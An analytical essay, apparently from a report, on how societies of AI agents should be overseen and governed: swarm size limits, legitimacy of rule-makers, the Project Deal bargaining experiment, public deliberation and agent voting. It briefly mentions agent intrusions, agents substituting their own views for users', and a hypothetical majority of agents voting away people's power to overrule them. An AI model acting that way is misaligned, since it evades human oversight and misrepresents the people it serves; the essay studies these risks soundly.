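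The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show what can happen but not how often it happens. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues say they didn't follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software they used, which isn't meant for agents that deal with many users. A careful operator could have prevented some of these failures.

### Should large swarms be illegal?

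Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that governments should forbid populations of agents too large for people to watch. He thinks agents need human supervision to behave well, and that people can supervise only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because nobody can keep track of what all the agents in a larger group are doing. He cites several intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including the one in July 2026, and an Anthropic report that hackers are already using swarms. Davenport would rather rely on people than have agents monitor one another, which researchers at Google DeepMind hope for but admit is an unsolved problem.

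One objection to a ban is that it would give up the benefits of large groups. Davenport himself mentions that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He adds that the company couldn't rule out that the agents had used data from a human researcher who was close to a solution. The example therefore supports both sides, because the agents solved the problem but OpenAI couldn't fully account for how they did it.

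A ban would also be hard to enforce. The law would have to define what counts as a single agent, even though one program can do the work of many agents. It would also have to cover agents that aren't meant to form a group, like those in OpenAI's July evaluations. Countries that enforced the ban could fall behind those that didn't, as with other strict limits on AI.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much supervision they need. One person can check only 240 actions a day, so ten agents that each took 200 actions a day would keep more than eight reviewers busy. A thousand agents that each needed approval once a week would take one reviewer less than five hours a day. Davenport's limit of ten is therefore too high for busy agents and too low for agents that rarely do anything consequential.

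Another reply is that people can oversee the rules instead of each act. This fits Bariach and Law's emphasis on the conditions under which agents meet. Traffic authorities set speed limits, count accidents and redesign dangerous junctions without watching every car. The marketplace's owner could similarly track complaints, refunds and audit results, and change a rule when they get worse. This work grows much more slowly than the number of actions.

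But people can correct a rule only after it has failed a few times, which is too late if one failure is a disaster. They would still have to approve irreversible actions individually, so the number of those actions would limit how many agents they could safely oversee. A government could enforce that limit by requiring a licence to run more agents, which an operator would get only by showing that it had enough people to approve the irreversible actions, audit a sample of the rest and halt the agents at any hour. The ten-thousand-agent research project might qualify if its agents could not access anything outside their own computers, while a group of twenty agents with access to customers' bank accounts might not.

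## Who has the right to set the rules, and to whom do they answer?

A government that licensed large agent populations would have to decide which actions are irreversible and how many reviewers an operator needs. Strict conditions would protect bank customers but might shut out small operators. People may disagree about whether such rules are wise and whether the government had the right to make them. They can also question a company's right to make its own rules.

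### Three tests of legitimacy

The right to make a rule can rest on three grounds: the people it affects helped make it, it serves them, or they can contest it before someone with the power to change it. Political scientists call the first two input and output legitimacy. For the third, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the political theorists Philip Pettit and Pierre Rosanvallon, who want authority to stay answerable to people even when its decisions are accurate.

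A rule can pass one test and fail the other two. Suppose buyers and sellers in the camera marketplace vote to abolish refunds in return for lower fees. Both groups had a say, but buyers may lose more on broken cameras than they save in fees, and they can't appeal. The owner could instead introduce generous refunds that serve buyers, but without consulting anyone or allowing appeals. An owner could also impose a harmful rule without consulting anyone, but let an independent ombudsman strike it down.

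People need more than a complaints form to contest rules effectively. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a duty to answer substantial objections and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. If 200 of 300 appeals against the marketplace's time limit for complaints succeed, the owner should probably change the limit instead of granting individual exceptions.

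A society of perfectly obedient agents can fail all three tests. Suppose the marketplace's owner, which earns a commission on every sale, orders buyers' agents to reveal the most their users would pay. A woman would pay up to 450 for a camera that the dealer would sell for 320. They might have settled on about 385, but her agent obeys the rule and reveals her limit, so the dealer asks for 450 and the agent accepts. The owner consulted no buyers, the rule costs them money, and the market doesn't hear complaints about its own rules.

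### Four possible rule-makers

Developers, platforms, states and the agents themselves could all make rules for an agent society, and each does differently on the three tests.

| Rule-maker | Do the people affected take part? | Do the rules serve them? | Can they contest the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sometimes, by invitation | Customers more than outsiders | By complaining to the company or suing it |
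| Platform | Rarely | Mainly the groups whose fees it needs | Usually under a process the platform wrote |
| Democratic state | Citizens vote, but foreigners don't | Partly, since governments need votes | In court, often slowly |
| The agents | Only if the agents represent them | Only if the agents' goals require it | Only if a person can overrule the agents |

A democratic state has the strongest claim to set the rules, because its citizens can vote the government out and take it to court. But agents trade across borders, and a buyer in Kenya has no vote on California's rules. Its claim would also weaken if governments came to need their citizens less, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. Developers' rules reach people in many countries at once. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another developer's model, but a buyer can't choose which model the seller's agent runs on.

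People also disagree about whom to trust. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports surveys that found relatively high trust in AI companies and lower trust in governments in Asia, and the reverse in Europe. The amount of oversight people wanted often depended on which kind of institution their society trusted. Many people would therefore doubt a single rule-maker for the whole world from the start. Trust doesn't prove legitimacy, though, because people can trust an institution that treats them badly.

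Participation also requires someone to decide who counts as affected. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes an agent that allocates resources for a city or power grid as a good candidate for government by its community, because its users are identifiable and people can reverse most of its mistakes. The paper excludes chatbots because they have no definite community and could cause a catastrophe. The camera marketplace falls in between because it has a list of its buyers and sellers, but not of the local shops that lose customers to it.

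Some agents may have no rule-maker. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on decentralised networks, hold their own cryptographic keys and can pay for their own computing, all without needing permission from any single human authority. A buyer cheated by such an agent may have nobody to complain to.

### Terms that nobody wrote

In November 2026, Baronchelli raised a similar problem for agents that do have identifiable owners. He starts from Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who speaks or acts for someone else, and an author, who owns what the actor does. A woman who authorises an agent to buy a camera is the author of the purchase, and the deal binds her as if she had made it herself. The dealer is the author of his side. But the customary prices and conditions that emerge when thousands of agents trade with one another have no author, and neither do the common expectations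 about which offers deserve an answer.

Suppose the marketplace lets traders set the deadline for complaints. Some sellers' agents offer 24 hours instead of ten days, and buyers' agents accept because the price is slightly lower. Other sellers copy them, and a year later every seller offers 24 hours. The woman's agent accepts this because otherwise she would get no camera. She authorised one purchase on the terms available, but she never agreed that sellers should stop offering longer deadlines.

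Human markets work this way too. Nobody voted on the price of bread, and most people sign standard contracts without negotiating. But many governments have consumer laws that override unfair terms even when people have signed them. Agents also make it harder for people to notice what is happening, because no person sees most of their exchanges. The terms may even reflect a quirk of the models, as in the naming game, where groups favoured letters that their members had no initial preference for.

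Baronchelli's argument shows that people's consent to individual deals can't justify a custom nobody planned. Such a custom can still be legitimate, but it has to serve those people or be open to challenge. He asks whether someone harmed by an outcome many agents produced together can reach a person with the authority to put it right. The dealer can refund one camera, but the woman needs a regulator or the market's owner to change the 24-hour limit.

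### Unequal agents in Project Deal

Some writers think agents will give people more say over what others do to them. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can bargain over the harms they impose on one another, and suggests that agents could help them do so. For example, 300 residents could each have an agent negotiate compensation from a company whose delivery drones fly over their homes. Today, negotiating 300 separate agreements would usually cost too much.

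How much people gain from such bargaining depends on the quality of their agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100. Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

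Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents earned $2.68 more on average as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

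People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, employees gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least this favorable to Opus about 17% of the time.

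The participants were volunteers from one company, trading inexpensive items. The deals that counted came from a market with only Opus agents, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. People might look more closely if their own savings were at stake. But Baronchelli points out that participants could see only the deal they got, not the one they might have had. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

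People won't contest a loss they can't see. A marketplace could reveal the gap between models by publishing the average prices each one achieves, but this wouldn't close the gap, because some users couldn't afford the better model.

People without an agent may do even worse. Baronchelli cites research by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or papers, some described by people and some by language models. The assistants favoured the descriptions written by language models more than human judges did.

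### A single sovereign or divided powers

Hobbes proposed a single sovereign as the solution to disorder. *Exorcising Hobbes’s Ghost*, a review of the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's book *Law for Leviathan*, explains that in the strictest version of this view the state is the only source of law, so law can't bind the state. A company or government with that kind of power over an agent society could settle every dispute, but nobody could contest its rules.

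Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as markets do. In a stock market, an exchange matches orders, a clearing house settles trades, a regulator investigates abuses and courts hear appeals. In the camera marketplace, the owner could run the trading, while a separate body set standard terms, an outside auditor kept the logs and a court heard appeals. This would prevent the owner from writing a rule, judging complaints about it and hiding the evidence. *Digital Gorilla* similarly uses separated powers and federalism to limit AI systems, which it treats as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises.

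Hobbes distrusted such arrangements. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* recounts that he compared corporations with independent judgement to worms in a man's entrails. The modern version of his objection is that when power is divided, nobody can settle a dispute between platforms. If the woman's platform orders a refund and the dealer's platform refuses to pay it, two independent appeal courts might each support their own platform.

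The objection applies most strongly to the few separate platforms that Baronchelli expects. They divide power by territory, so each platform is still sovereign within its own territory. He wants to divide power by function, but this settles disputes between platforms only if one of the functions is to judge those disputes.

Payment card networks settle disputes between banks that have no authority over each other. When a shopper disputes a charge, her bank and the shop's bank follow the network's procedure, and the network can decide the case if they still disagree. Agent platforms could likewise name a shared arbitrator before they let their agents trade with each other. A dominant platform might refuse, because it gains from having disputes judged under its own rules, so governments may need to make arbitration compulsory.

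*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes rules and governance part of the definition of an agent society, so it excludes agents on the open internet that have no shared protocol, norms or way to resolve disputes. But those agents can still harm people, who then have even less chance of getting help.

### Asking the public

Public participation could give people a say in rules that no one would otherwise have written. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political and sexual content and on criticism of conspiracy theories.

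In effect, participants advised OpenAI on rules that it continued to control. OpenAI adopted some of the suggested changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had chosen the questions, didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they meant, and said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. The company acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

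Members of the public can also write the principles themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues trained a model on a constitution that about 1,000 Americans helped write by proposing principles and voting on them. The model was less biased than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and about as good at language and mathematics. This is some evidence that rules written by the public can serve people well, but the participants could not require a company to use them.

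Other exercises give people time to learn and discuss. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups, in a forum run by Stanford University with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about medical and financial agents but more open to them if users had to approve final actions. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing, which is a reason for caution about Hadfield's idea of agents that learn norms by watching. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the event as public consultation, so the companies still decide what to do with the results.

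Some governments have also consulted residents about AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. California opened an online programme to every resident, and *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists holding AI companies accountable for harm among the three most popular themes. An open invitation reaches more people, but those who respond may be unusually interested or angry. Random selection reduces this problem, though people can still decline.

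In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly for all of humanity, independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could include people who have no vote in the countries where those companies are based. But it would still depend on governments or companies to carry out its decisions.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, want people to help design the software as well as write policy. They argue that AI agents are subject to rules and also shape the rules others act under. People would define and record each agent's objectives, lead the audits, and share authority among many local centres. Almeida and colleagues warn against adding another layer of algorithmic controllers for every problem, because each layer leaves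 people less room to decide. They also acknowledge that machines act faster than people can oversee, so human auditors would have to rely mostly on samples.

### Agents that represent people

Few people have time to deliberate on every rule that affects them. The Snohomish assembly put in more than 1,000 hours of work, or at least 25 hours per member. The Collective Intelligence Project therefore proposes "representative agents" that model a person's preferences, goals and values. If a state planned to phase out petrol cars, for example, each citizen's agent could estimate the effect on that person's finances and health, and tell legislators under what conditions the person would accept the plan.

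Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested such representatives by having 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). People joined a discussion with AI agents directly, had an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part directly, and the single system came last. Having a representative closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

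Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. If a person wants to split a budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the score is 80 out of 100. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least.

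So representation was unequal here, as it was in Project Deal. This time the instructions made a difference, which gives an advantage to people who know how to write them. A fair procedure would have to limit the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and perhaps give everyone the same model, though a shared model would give its developer more influence over the result.

In an earlier experiment on rules for swarms of agents, the agents suggested sensible measures, such as human approval for high-stakes actions. The problem was that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, whereas people would probably have argued for longer.

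Opinions also became more alike on Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (*Habermolt*, 2026) examined 140 deliberations involving 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. Opinions based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents that had stored more information about their users didn't produce more distinctive opinions, so the model's own views may have replaced the users'.

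Habermolt lets users correct or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email highlights the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Agents that represent people need this kind of check, but it works only if people read the emails.

AI models of individual people are also more accurate for some groups than for others. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built such models from people's answers to 500 questions, then compared the models' answers with those people's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. The models did worse on political questions, and were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. They were based on GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better. But if the pattern persists, AI representatives would be most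 accurate for the people politicians already hear from most.

Such models may still help estimate what a population wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that they improved estimates of collective preferences when researchers had data from only a small share of people. It also warned that citizens might stop trying to understand what they are voting on, and that a government could use the same models to monitor them.

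A faithful representative also has to know which of a person's wishes to follow. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes a delegate, which votes as the person would, from a trustee, which acts in the person's long-term interest. A delegate might vote against a tax that the person dislikes, while a trustee might support the tax because it pays for the person's future care. A trustee could serve people better, but they would need a way to dismiss it, because otherwise it could justify almost any vote as being for their own good.

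### Keeping the people who run agents from capturing the rules

Rules for agents will need frequent revision, and the companies that run agents have the most money, data and expertise to bring to it. These companies can shape the outcome without controlling the final vote if they control what happens before or after it.

Companies that ask people to help set rules can still control the agenda. OpenAI's participants could judge only the questions the company had chosen. The same problem affects rules drafted by AI agents. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents debate a constitution, but someone still had to decide what they would debate. The paper found the results useful for assisting human lawmakers but not for replacing them.

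Whoever runs the software can also ignore a decision. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* gives the example of Social.coop, a social media server that its members govern democratically. Its technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. One proposal is to let software with administrator's powers apply decisions automatically. Somebody would still have to maintain that software, and the members would need a way to check that person's work.

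Random selection makes the vote itself harder to capture. Suppose a panel of 15 people decides on changes to the marketplace's rules, and a fifth of the people eligible for it have financial ties to the owner. A randomly drawn panel then has about a 0.4% chance of having a majority with ties. If two-fifths of the eligible people have ties, the chance is about 21%, so the marketplace should also exclude people who depend on the owner.

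The marketplace could combine these protections. A fixed number of buyers or sellers could put a proposal on the agenda, and the random panel could hire its own experts with money from trading fees. The owner would have a month to carry out the panel's decision, and an outside auditor would check that this was done. In an emergency, the owner could change a rule immediately, but the change would expire after two weeks unless the panel approved it. This process would be slower and more expensive than letting the owner decide, so it makes sense for rules that affect many people but not for small adjustments to bidding.

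### Should agents have a vote?

Agents may know better than anyone which rules cause problems in practice. Helping to make the rules might also make them more likely to obey. *AgentCity* cites research by Ostrom and others which found that people comply more with rules they made themselves than with identical rules that others imposed. Nobody knows whether this is true of agents, which may vote for a rule without becoming committed to it.

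The biggest problem is that operators can gain votes by copying their agents. Suppose 1,000 agents have one vote each, and one operator runs 100 of them. The operator can raise its share of the vote from 10% to 53% by adding 900 copies. A better method of counting votes doesn't prevent this, although current methods need improvement. *AgentCity* cites a survey of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents, in which 68% used a dictator or a simple plurality vote. None used a method that both has proven resistance to capture and always chooses an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one.

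Giving each operator one vote would stop the copying, as long as the marketplace verified who the operators were. But buyers without an agent would still have no vote, and if most agents ran on one model, its developer could influence the outcome through training. The agents in Emergence World's Claude town cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, so a vote among similar agents may be weak evidence of whether a rule is good.

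Agents could reasonably vote on operational rules, such as the minimum increase between bids, as long as people can reverse the result. They could also vote on behalf of a person who has seen the question and can change the answer. People should keep constitutional decisions, including whether agents vote at all, because a majority of agents could otherwise vote to remove people's power to overrule them.

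Letting only humans set the rules would be harder to defend if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, because the rules would then affect the agents too. Even so, the agents wouldn't necessarily need an equal vote. Children can't vote in national elections, but courts protect their interests and adults can speak for them. Companies are legal persons and can sue, but they can't vote. People could give agents a hearing on similar terms and limit how many copies of an agent could make the same case.
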